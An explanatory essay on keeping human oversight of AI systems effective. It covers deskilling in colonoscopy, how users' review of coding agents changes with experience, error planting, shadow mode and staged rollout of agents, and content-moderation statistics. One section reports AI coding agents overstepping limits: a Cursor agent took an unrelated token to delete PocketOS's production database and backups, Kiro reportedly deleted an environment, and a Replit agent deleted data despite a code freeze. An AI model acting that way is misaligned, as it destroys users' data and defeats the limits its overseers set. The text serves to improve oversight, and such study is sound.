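*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI for spotting polyps. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence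 interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite a 2020 mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected a computer to help.

The Polish centres also became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer to find, although the drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that the AI alone was responsible.

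Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. A loss of unaided skill wouldn't explain that drop unless the doctors had also become less careful when using it.

Whatever the cause, a decline in doctors' unaided performance can make an AI look more helpful than it is. Detection with the AI was about 3 percentage points higher than detection by unaided doctors in the same three months, but about 3 points lower than the same doctors had achieved before the AI was introduced.

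A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

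The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They also didn't find more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore fade once people stop expecting help. If so, the Polish result may reflect a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection held up, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the finding. However, ordinary learning over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

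### Inattention or a sensible change of method

Reviewers who check less aren't necessarily being careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

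Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent if most of its mistakes are easy to undo. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of close monitoring than it seems. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if experienced users were no more alert. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone.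 None of these figures measures how many errors users missed.

Anthropic's later data suggest that people review some requests more carefully than others. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan gives them a real choice, while most permission prompts concern routine commands. Users may be right to spend more effort on plans, but the test with dangerous commands suggests that they hardly check the prompts.

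The correction rate would be misleading even with a perfectly sensible reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts of financial briefs. Looking up one line took 3 minutes of the reviewer's time, and a missed error lost 10 hours. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

On those figures, the best amount of checking depends on how often the drafts are wrong:

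- **If 7% of drafts are wrong**, nine lookups are the best choice. They cost 27 minutes per draft and save 42 on average.
- **If 4% of drafts are wrong**, nine lookups cost 27 minutes and save only 24. A single lookup costs 3 minutes and saves about 8, which makes it the best choice.

As the drafting AI's error rate fell from 7% to 4%, a sensible reviewer would go from nine lookups to one. Recorded corrections would fall from 7% of drafts to about 1.3%, so the AI would look more than five times better, although its error rate had fallen by less than half. Errors that got past the reviewer would rise from none to 2.7% of drafts.

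The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and people would have different catch rates. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer weighs the full harm of a missed error. A developer who skips a check often has to fix the damage herself, but when a physician approves an unsafe prescription, the patient suffers most of the harm. Saving time on checks can then make sense for the reviewer even when it is wrong for the organisation.

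### Testing the countermeasures

The evidence for training and better explanations as remedies is discouraging. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI and still followed bad advice, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that showed a software agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

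Planting errors with known answers is more useful because it measures the reviewer's catch rate directly. Suppose the organisation in the first example plants 50 errors among the less careful reviewer's cases, and she catches 20. Her catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%. Leaving out the planted cases, she corrects 2% of the AI's decisions. Dividing 2% by 40% gives an AI error rate of 5%, and the interval gives a range of about 3.7% to 7.2%, so the AI probably hasn't improved to 2.5%.

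This method has several weaknesses. Fifty planted errors in a month would double the number of errors the reviewer sees, and she may catch a larger share of them when errors are common. Spreading them over several months would reduce this problem but delay the result. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would again overstate her catch rate. If the organisation tells her straight away that she has missed one, she may check the next few cases unusually well, as people did after visible failures in *Looks Fine to Me*. In live work, software has to withdraw any planted error she approves before it harms someone.

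Blind second reading tests the reviewer on real errors. A second person decides a random sample of the cases the first reviewer accepted, without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI's. In the example, the less careful reviewer accepts 980 decisions, of which 30 are wrong. With the better AI and the careful reviewer, 5 of the 980 are wrong. A second reader who catches 80% of errors would find about 5 in a sample of 200 in the first situation and about 1 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the two situations apart.

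Using a second reader takes more work, because that person has to redo each case in full and someone has to settle any disagreements. In Utah's prescription pilot, sending the second physicians a sample of the accepted renewals along with the disputed ones would have given the state a better estimate of the errors prior review was missing.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer records their independent judgment but doesn't prevent them from deferring afterwards. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, but when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their answer 35% of the time. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding first helped. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether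 the AI gave its opinion first or second.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer may protect against bias, but the record of their first answers may matter more when deciding whether to give the AI more control. If reviewers still initially disagree with the AI in 6% of cases but finally overrule it in only 2%, down from 4%, they are deferring to it more often, and someone has to check whether they were right to. Deciding every case independently would use up most of the time the AI saves, so this is practical mainly for a random sample.

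Regular practice without the AI is meant to preserve the skill needed for a rollback, but practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. Until there is one, organisations should score the unaided work as well as schedule it. A reviewer who regularly decides old cases with known outcomes gets practice, and her results can reveal a decline before anyone has to depend on her working alone.

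## When each action shapes the next: AI in operations

When an AI runs a computer system or a laboratory, each action changes the conditions for the next. Prescriptions, X-rays and loan applications are mostly separate cases, so if an AI misjudges one patient's prescription renewal, the next patient's request is unaffected.

Suppose an AI runs in shadow mode while an engineer repairs a slow database. The AI first recommends restarting the wrong server. The engineer restarts the right one, and the AI makes its second recommendation in the situation she has created. The record may show one disagreement followed by 49 agreements. It can't show what the AI would have done with a healthy server down and the database still slow, because in shadow mode the AI always continues from the engineer's action rather than from its own mistake.

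### How errors grow over a sequence

If an AI agrees with the engineer at 99% of steps, and its deviations are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without deviating. Some deviations are harmless, since there is often more than one good way to fix a fault. When a deviation is a real mistake, the damage depends on what happens afterward.

The table shows two extremes for an AI that makes a mistake at 1% of steps while things are going normally. At one extreme it recovers immediately, and at the other it never recovers, so every step from its first mistake onwards is wrong.

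| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Average wrong steps, immediate recovery | Average wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 37.2 |

If an AI cannot recover from an error, going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the average number of wrong steps. For a small error rate ε per step and a sequence of T steps, that average is roughly εT²/2, because a longer sequence has both more chances for an error and more steps for that error to affect.

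Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Imitation learning trains an AI to copy an expert's actions. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the average total cost over T steps, then:

J(AI) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Shadow mode measures ε, which is how often the AI departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert's own actions lead to. With 50 steps and an ε of 1%, the AI could lose up to 25 more steps than the expert. This is higher than the 10.9 in the table because the mistakes may all come at the start. For example, an AI with a 50% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one later also averages 1% over 50 steps. If it can't recover, it loses all 50 steps half the time, an average of 25.

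This is a worst case, and mistakes do less damage in many tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a smaller upper limit of u·T·ε on the extra cost, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an engineer can always repair a mistake at a cost of 3 or less, the limit for 50 steps is 3 × 50 × 0.01 = 1.5. If the AI can delete the only copy of a database, u may be as large as the number of steps left, and the limit again grows quadratically with the number of steps.

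In this second formula, however, ε is the AI's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. An organisation therefore can't put the 1% from a shadow run into the formula and conclude that the AI is safe because its mistakes are easy to repair. It first has to measure ε while the AI is acting.

Later work has made the theory less pessimistic. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that with a suitable training method, the number of demonstrations an AI needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. This holds if the experts always do the same thing in the same situation and the AI's model can represent what they do. For experts whose choices vary, as engineers' choices presumably do, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. The result also concerns training, so it doesn't make 99% agreement in a shadow run a reliable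 forecast.

An AI that decides alone also has to notice its own mistakes, with no expert to take over. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training software agents to do this, describes error recovery as still difficult and reports that its training helps "to some extent". Another approach, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), saves matching copies of an agent's working memory and its environment. The paper found that agents completed more long engineering tasks when they could return to an earlier copy and try again. This works only where software controls the whole environment, so it can't recall an email or a payment.

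### Learning from the AI's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert controls the system, and software records each situation and what the expert did. The AI trains on these records.
2. The AI controls the system for some or all of the next round. In every situation that comes up, the expert also indicates the right action, even when the AI is the one acting.
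3. The new records join the old ones, the AI trains on all of them, and the process repeats.

Control in round i follows the rule:

πᵢ = βᵢ·π_expert + (1 − βᵢ)·π_AI

At each step, the expert acts with probability βᵢ and the AI acts otherwise. Choosing one action avoids averaging the two, which could cause a collision if one were a left turn and the other a right turn. βᵢ starts at 1 and falls towards 0.

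Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game where a bad turn sends the kart off a track floating in space. An AI trained only on a person's driving didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the AI no longer fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., an AI trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrations came from a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so they never showed how to get away from one.

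The Mario test also illustrates a drawback of gradual handover. When the expert's share of control fell by only a tenth each round, the AI learned more slowly than when the share halved, because it spent less time in situations its own actions had created. But quick handover is easy in a game, where a kart that falls off the track reappears on it.

DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who can identify the right action in any situation, including strange ones that no expert would have caused. It also requires many rounds and a model that can do well on all the collected data. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that these conditions often fail for agents built on language models. It may not be clear until much later whether a step was right, and the expert, often a larger AI model, makes mistakes.

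The method has still helped such agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a small model and a larger teacher take turns at random on software repairs, with the teacher's share shrinking over time. Their better agent fixed 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative training method. That alternative also trained the small model on situations its own actions led to, so the 3.6-point gain measures the benefit of mixing in the teacher's actions and is little evidence of how much the agent gained from encountering its own mistakes.

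For an organisation, the practical lesson is that an AI needs somewhere to act and make mistakes before it acts on the live system.

### Shadowing an agent that acts

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows on the software-hosting platform, recommends introducing a workflow in increasingly realistic steps. The workflow first only writes reports, then previews the exact changes it would make. If necessary, it next makes real changes to a target outside production (the live system that users depend on). It changes production directly only after these steps. Other designs add simulated replies from the systems the agent uses, and limits on what it may do when it first goes live.

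| Stage | What the agent does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Reads live data and describes what it finds | The exact changes it would make |
| Previewed changes | Lists changes for people to inspect | Whether they work, and what it would do next |
| Simulated replies | Carries on after each action, using invented results | How the real systems respond, including delays and side effects |
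| Trial writes | Makes real changes to a copy or a test target | Production load, real users and production permissions |
| Limited permissions | Changes production within set limits | Anything beyond those limits, and rare faults |

In the first two stages, the agent never has to respond to the results of its own actions. The stage with simulated replies is the first that can reveal compounding errors, although its results are only as reliable as the simulation.

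GitHub uses "shadow evaluation" to mean trial writes, in which the agent does change something, whereas "shadow mode" usually means the first two stages. GitHub recommends previews when the main risk is poor judgement. Trial writes are necessary when the team needs to know whether the changes themselves work, for instance when two copies of a workflow might update the same record at once.

The digital bank Nubank has published unusually detailed results on simulated replies for its agent, which helps customers in Brazil with card problems. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI plays the customer and software intercepts each request the agent makes to the bank's systems. If the agent asks to reissue a card, the software returns a plausible answer without sending one. The simulator's answers must be consistent, so that a record the agent looks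 up twice doesn't change for no reason.

The bank used this to compare 29 configurations of its agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then tested the one it selected with real customers. In the live comparison, the share of sessions in which customers completed their task without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This is much stronger evidence than a good simulated score, but it doesn't test for rare, serious damage, and the simulation didn't use the bank's real systems. Alcobaça and colleagues report that simulated and live scores were highly correlated, but they compared only four versions of the agent.

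A test environment and live data tend to expose different faults. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared isolated tests with shadow mode in an experiment on upgrades to robots' software. Shadow mode found faults that the isolated tests had missed, with an average per run of 17 cases in which the software drifted from its policies and 8 in which its repeated attempts at a task became unstable under live timing. But the isolated tests caught every case in which an upgrade had made the robot worse at recovering from faults. This fits the earlier argument, since a system shows how well it recovers only when it acts.

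Trial writes have to test each step of a change as well as its result. An agent that moves traffic from one network link to another may leave everything correctly connected at the end, but if it shuts the old link before the new one is ready, users lose their connection during the move. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, therefore recommends making changes in steps and checking each one. It also recommends introducing faults deliberately, because real incidents are too rare to show how an agent handles them.

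When the agent reaches production, a canary release can limit what it does as well as its share of cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on which tools the agent may use, how many times it may use them, the data it can reach, its running time and its budget. Limiting its share of traffic may be enough if the agent only summarises documents. An agent that changes records may need a person to approve each change, because restoring its old settings doesn't undo what it has already done in other systems.

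Security teams also have to deal with attackers who react to what the AI does. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes four tests for an AI that helps search an organisation's records for signs of an attack: replaying past incidents, staged attacks in which attackers and defenders work together, shadow mode, and limited production use. A replay can't show how an attacker would have responded to the AI's actions, because the attacker's moves are already fixed. A staged attack can show this, but only for methods the staff think to try.

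The AI that De La Cruz and colleagues describe can only read data, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. A badly designed search can still expose private information, run up a large bill or mislead an analyst. The records may also contain text written by an attacker, which the AI could mistake for an instruction. To limit these risks, they propose approved search templates, limits on time and volume, and human approval for sensitive searches. They present the scheme as a plausible design and haven't yet shown that it works in production.

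### An agent that mostly reads

Amazon's Kiro team divides the work in a similar way. It uses Kiro, an AI coding tool, to investigate alarms from the team's own service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when the service's replies were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, which narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

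In this work, 96.9% of the agent's actions only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. A wrong reading doesn't damage the service, but mistakes can still compound in the investigation, because each result determines where the agent looks next. In the 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an Anthropic reliability engineer, rates AI as superhuman at observing logs but still weak at separating causes from correlations. The on-call engineer's decision is therefore a useful check, if she has time to question a confident diagnosis at 2:46 in the morning. The example is also a single alarm, chosen by a developer on the team that runs Kiro, so it can't show how often the agent is wrong.

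### Three agents that damaged production systems

Agents with more authority have done serious damage. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026. The outage at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lasted 30 hours.

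The agent was supposed to be working in staging, a separate environment for tests. When a credential there didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token (a code that software uses in place of a password) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete production data.

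The hosting company, Railway, gives its side in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through the website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. It also delayed the deletion of backups, which had seemed to disappear along with the database.

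PocketOS's founder blames Railway for giving no warning of how much the token could do. Railway replies that it offers narrower tokens, but concedes that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had put the agent in what it thought was a safe stage, but nothing enforced that stage's limits, so the agent could do anything that the credentials it found allowed, whatever its task was.

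The second incident, in December 2025, involved Kiro itself. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers let the tool make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this explanation and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It adds that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions.

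A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for permission before acting, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. This is compatible with the newspaper's account. The role's permissions made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which brings back a form of prior review and suggests that the company thought one person's approval was too weak a check.

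In the third incident, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported, based on his posts, that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to production, but the agent could still write to the database, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it.

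A test of how well the agent did its assigned task might have missed all of these failures. Before promoting an agent, an organisation also needs to list every credential the agent can reach and try the forbidden actions on a copy of the system to confirm that they are blocked.

### AI failures and ordinary failures

The PocketOS incident needed both weak access control and an agent that improvised. An ordinary script for managing web domains, given the same access, wouldn't have looked for another credential and used it to delete a database. But overly broad tokens, misconfigured roles and instant deletion are old problems that could turn any mistake into a disaster. Fixing access control is usually the better priority, because it limits the damage from people, scripts and AI alike.

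Other failures involve AI even though no AI acted. After a series of outages in November 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that IT teams had been rushing to fix security flaws uncovered by AI, and that some of the fixes caused system failures. These were failures of ordinary software updates, made more likely by the pace at which AI was finding flaws. They show that faster work in one part of an organisation can overload the checks in another, but they are not evidence against giving AI agents authority.

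### Systems that were each tested alone

Automated systems can also fail together when each works properly by itself. In an invented example, a website receives 600 requests a second and runs on 10 servers, each of which can handle 100. The load on each server is therefore 60%. The company wants to introduce two AIs:

- **A cost AI** shuts down servers that aren't needed, as long as the load on the rest stays below 90%.
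- **A repair AI** takes a server out of service and restarts it if its load goes above 85%, which has usually meant a fault.

In shadow mode, the engineers keep all 10 servers running. The cost AI recommends keeping 7, which would put the load at 86%, and the engineers agree that this is safe. The actual load is 60%, so the repair AI correctly recommends no action, and both AIs pass.

When both go live, the cost AI cuts the number of servers to 7. The repair AI treats the 86% load as a fault and takes one server out of service, which raises the load on the other 6 to 100%. It then removes another, and the remaining 5 would need to run at 120%, so the website starts to fail. Neither AI has broken its rules, but the repair AI's test never included a busy, healthy server because the engineers had never run the servers that way.

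Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects more incidents of this general kind. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he compares an AI agent on call to an automatic control system and points out that the agent is itself extremely complex. An organisation that adds one to keep a complicated system healthy therefore has a more complicated system to understand.

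Agents can also pass errors to each other through shared data. An agent that reads a record while another agent is still updating it may treat the record as correct and act on it. Cockroach Labs, a database company that sells a product for this problem, warns that such errors spread from step to step without an obvious failure and become harder to undo the further they spread.

In automated laboratories, the same process can cause physical harm. A faulty sensor can give the planning AI wrong information about an experiment, and the AI may then send a robot an instruction that is correctly written but dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes simulating each operation and checking it against fixed safety limits before the equipment moves. A separate controller then monitors the equipment and alters any command that would take it outside those limits. This protects against a bad plan from any source,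 but it depends on accurate sensors and correct limits.

Testing every combination of systems soon becomes impractical. Ten automated systems form 45 pairs, before counting larger groups. An organisation can reduce the risk by giving authority to one system at a time and retesting the earlier systems under the new conditions. In the example, if the cost AI had gone live first, the engineers would have seen the repair AI, still in shadow mode, recommend restarting healthy servers. The company could also set a limit that neither AI can override, such as a minimum of 8 servers in service. The load would then be 75%, which would not trigger the repair AI.

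## What happens when review is removed: content moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules or the law, and removing or hiding them. Large platforms have moved closer than hospitals to letting AI decide alone, because they make millions of these decisions every week and a single mistake usually does less harm than a wrong prescription. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires them to publish figures on how they moderate content.

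### How platforms raise automation

Moderation AI usually includes a classifier, a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. At first, a platform may use the scores only to rank posts, so reviewers see the likeliest violations sooner. It then removes posts above a high threshold automatically and leaves the rest of the queue to people. As the platform lowers the threshold, the AI removes more of the posts that reviewers used to judge. Eventually, reviewers mainly handle appeals, a form of retrospective review that happens only when somebody objects.

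A platform can also use AI to clear harmless posts from the review queue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does this with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) when they have high confidence that a post breaks no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If the AI is wrong, a harmful post stays up, and its author has no reason to appeal.

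Meta runs new tools in shadow mode before launch. Its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that Meta logs what a tool would have done while reviewers check its accuracy on current posts. After launch, Meta monitors how many posts the tool removes, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed.

### What the European reports show

Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU from January to June 2025, 81% of them automatically. Nearly half of all removals were spam. Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%, and it varies widely by type of violation:

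| Reason for removal | Pieces removed | Removed automatically | Restorations per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 91% | 94 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16 |
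| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35 |

Complaints succeeded more often in the heavily automated categories, possibly because the AI makes more mistakes than human reviewers do. But the difference could also arise because users are more willing to contest some kinds of removal than others, and because some of the restorations followed complaints from an earlier period.

Meta's main published indicator of accuracy is the automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that Meta later reverses. The combined rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%. For ordinary content on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was above 20% in Italian, Spanish and Dutch. All 24 language rates were higher than the combined rate, which covers more than Facebook posts, so 4.1% is a poor guide to the AI's accuracy on Facebook posts in Italian.

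The overturn rate also misses wrongful removals that nobody contests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals was wrong. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share at about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram by mid-2026. These figures are worldwide and include removals by people, so they are only roughly comparable with the overturn rate, but they suggest that reversals may reveal only about half of the wrongful removals.

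TikTok is more automated. It removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU from July to December 2025, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports TikTok's claim that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. The other 2.4% would amount to about 2.5 million wrong removals in six months. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or nearly 5%, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*.

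None of these error rates covers harmful posts that stay up. The important measure for those is recall, also called sensitivity, which is the share of violating posts that the system catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported that its automated systems had an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, but a recall of 52%. Accuracy can be that high even when the system misses nearly half of the violating posts, because nearly all posts are harmless.

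Some of the recall figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' videos and comments but 99.96% for advertisements. TikTok reported 93.8%, which is also the share of violating content it says automation dealt with. If TikTok calculated both the same way, its "recall" leaves out every violation that neither the AI nor a person found.

Trujillo and colleagues also found that the reports often conflict with the EU's public database, where platforms must record individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but recorded no decision in the database as fully automated. The reports are therefore useful for seeing how much moderation platforms have automated, but they are weak evidence of how well the automation works.

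### The masking effect

Suppose an AI makes 1 million moderation decisions a day and gets 4% of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision before it takes effect and catch three quarters of the errors, so 1% of the final decisions are wrong. If people working without AI also got 1% wrong, the platform could test carefully and correctly conclude that AI with reviewers works as well as people alone.

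The platform then removes the reviewers. Users now experience 40,000 wrong decisions a day instead of 10,000, although the AI hasn't changed. The earlier test measured the AI and the reviewers together, so it hid the AI's own error rate.

If reviewers catch a share q of the AI's errors and never change a correct decision, removing review multiplies the errors by:

1 / (1 − q)

The better the reviewers are, the more the combined record of AI and reviewers understates the AI's own error rate. The AI's rate is 4 times the combined rate when reviewers catch 75% of errors, and 10 times when they catch 90%.

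The platform may also record fewer errors after it removes review. With review, it recorded 30,000 corrections a day. If half of the AI's errors are wrongful removals, and a tenth of the affected users appeal successfully, it now records 2,000 a day. Recorded errors have fallen by 93%, while uncorrected errors have risen from 10,000 to 38,000 a day.

Removing review gradually makes the increase in errors harder to see in the overall figures. If the platform stops reviewing a random tenth of decisions, the overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.3%. But the error rate in the unreviewed tenth is 4%, so the platform can find the problem early if it measures those decisions separately. Before removing any review, it can also estimate the AI's own error rate by using blind second readings to find the errors that reviewers missed.

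### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's automated systems normally flagged suspicious videos, and people decided what to do about many of them. In March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube sent most of its reviewers home and announced that these systems would remove more videos without human review.

YouTube explained that August that it had to choose between leaving up more harmful videos and removing more harmless ones. In sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it chose to remove more and accepted lower accuracy. Removals in those areas more than tripled. YouTube's transparency figures show the overall change:

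| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements nearly quadrupled. The additional removals may have been even less accurate than the average suggests. Appeals rose by about 159,000 from the previous quarter, and reinstatements rose by about 120,000. If YouTube's other removals led to as many appeals and reinstatements as before, about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded.

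Even so, fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal in either quarter, so these figures don't measure how many of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. YouTube generally didn't issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos removed without human review. This was a sensible way to limit the harm, but it gave people less reason to appeal.

In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. He said the machines were fast but less precise than people.

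The figures fit the masking effect, since YouTube was now removing videos that reviewers would have kept up. But YouTube also deliberately accepted more mistakes, and the figures don't separate the two causes. The pandemic changed what people uploaded and watched, and the sudden loss of staff left little time to test new thresholds. A platform that automates gradually can stop after the first bad results, so it should do less damage than YouTube did. The YouTube case is evidence that reviewers had been preventing many errors, but it is a weaker guide to how many errors a gradual handover would cause.

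Facebook, by contrast, acted on less content about suicide and self-injury that spring, because it had fewer reviewers and relied heavily on them in that area. Losing reviewers can therefore lead to too few removals as well as too many, depending on what the platform allows its AI to do without them.

### Meta's and TikTok's plans

LLMs can now use the context of a post in ways that the classifiers of 2020 often couldn't, and the DSA now gives European users rights to an explanation and an appeal. Platforms have also had time since then to test new tools in the background.

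Meta at first reduced automation. In January 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", and the company mostly limited automated scanning to serious violations. Reported mistakes fell, but Social Media Today points out that a platform that removes much less content will also make fewer wrongful removals. Meta's proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over the same period.

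The company has since turned to LLMs. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more enforcement to AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, who employ many of its reviewers. People would keep making the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. That would still be a lot of work if the number of appeals stayed the same. In the first half of 2025, Facebook closed 109 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically, and received 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts.

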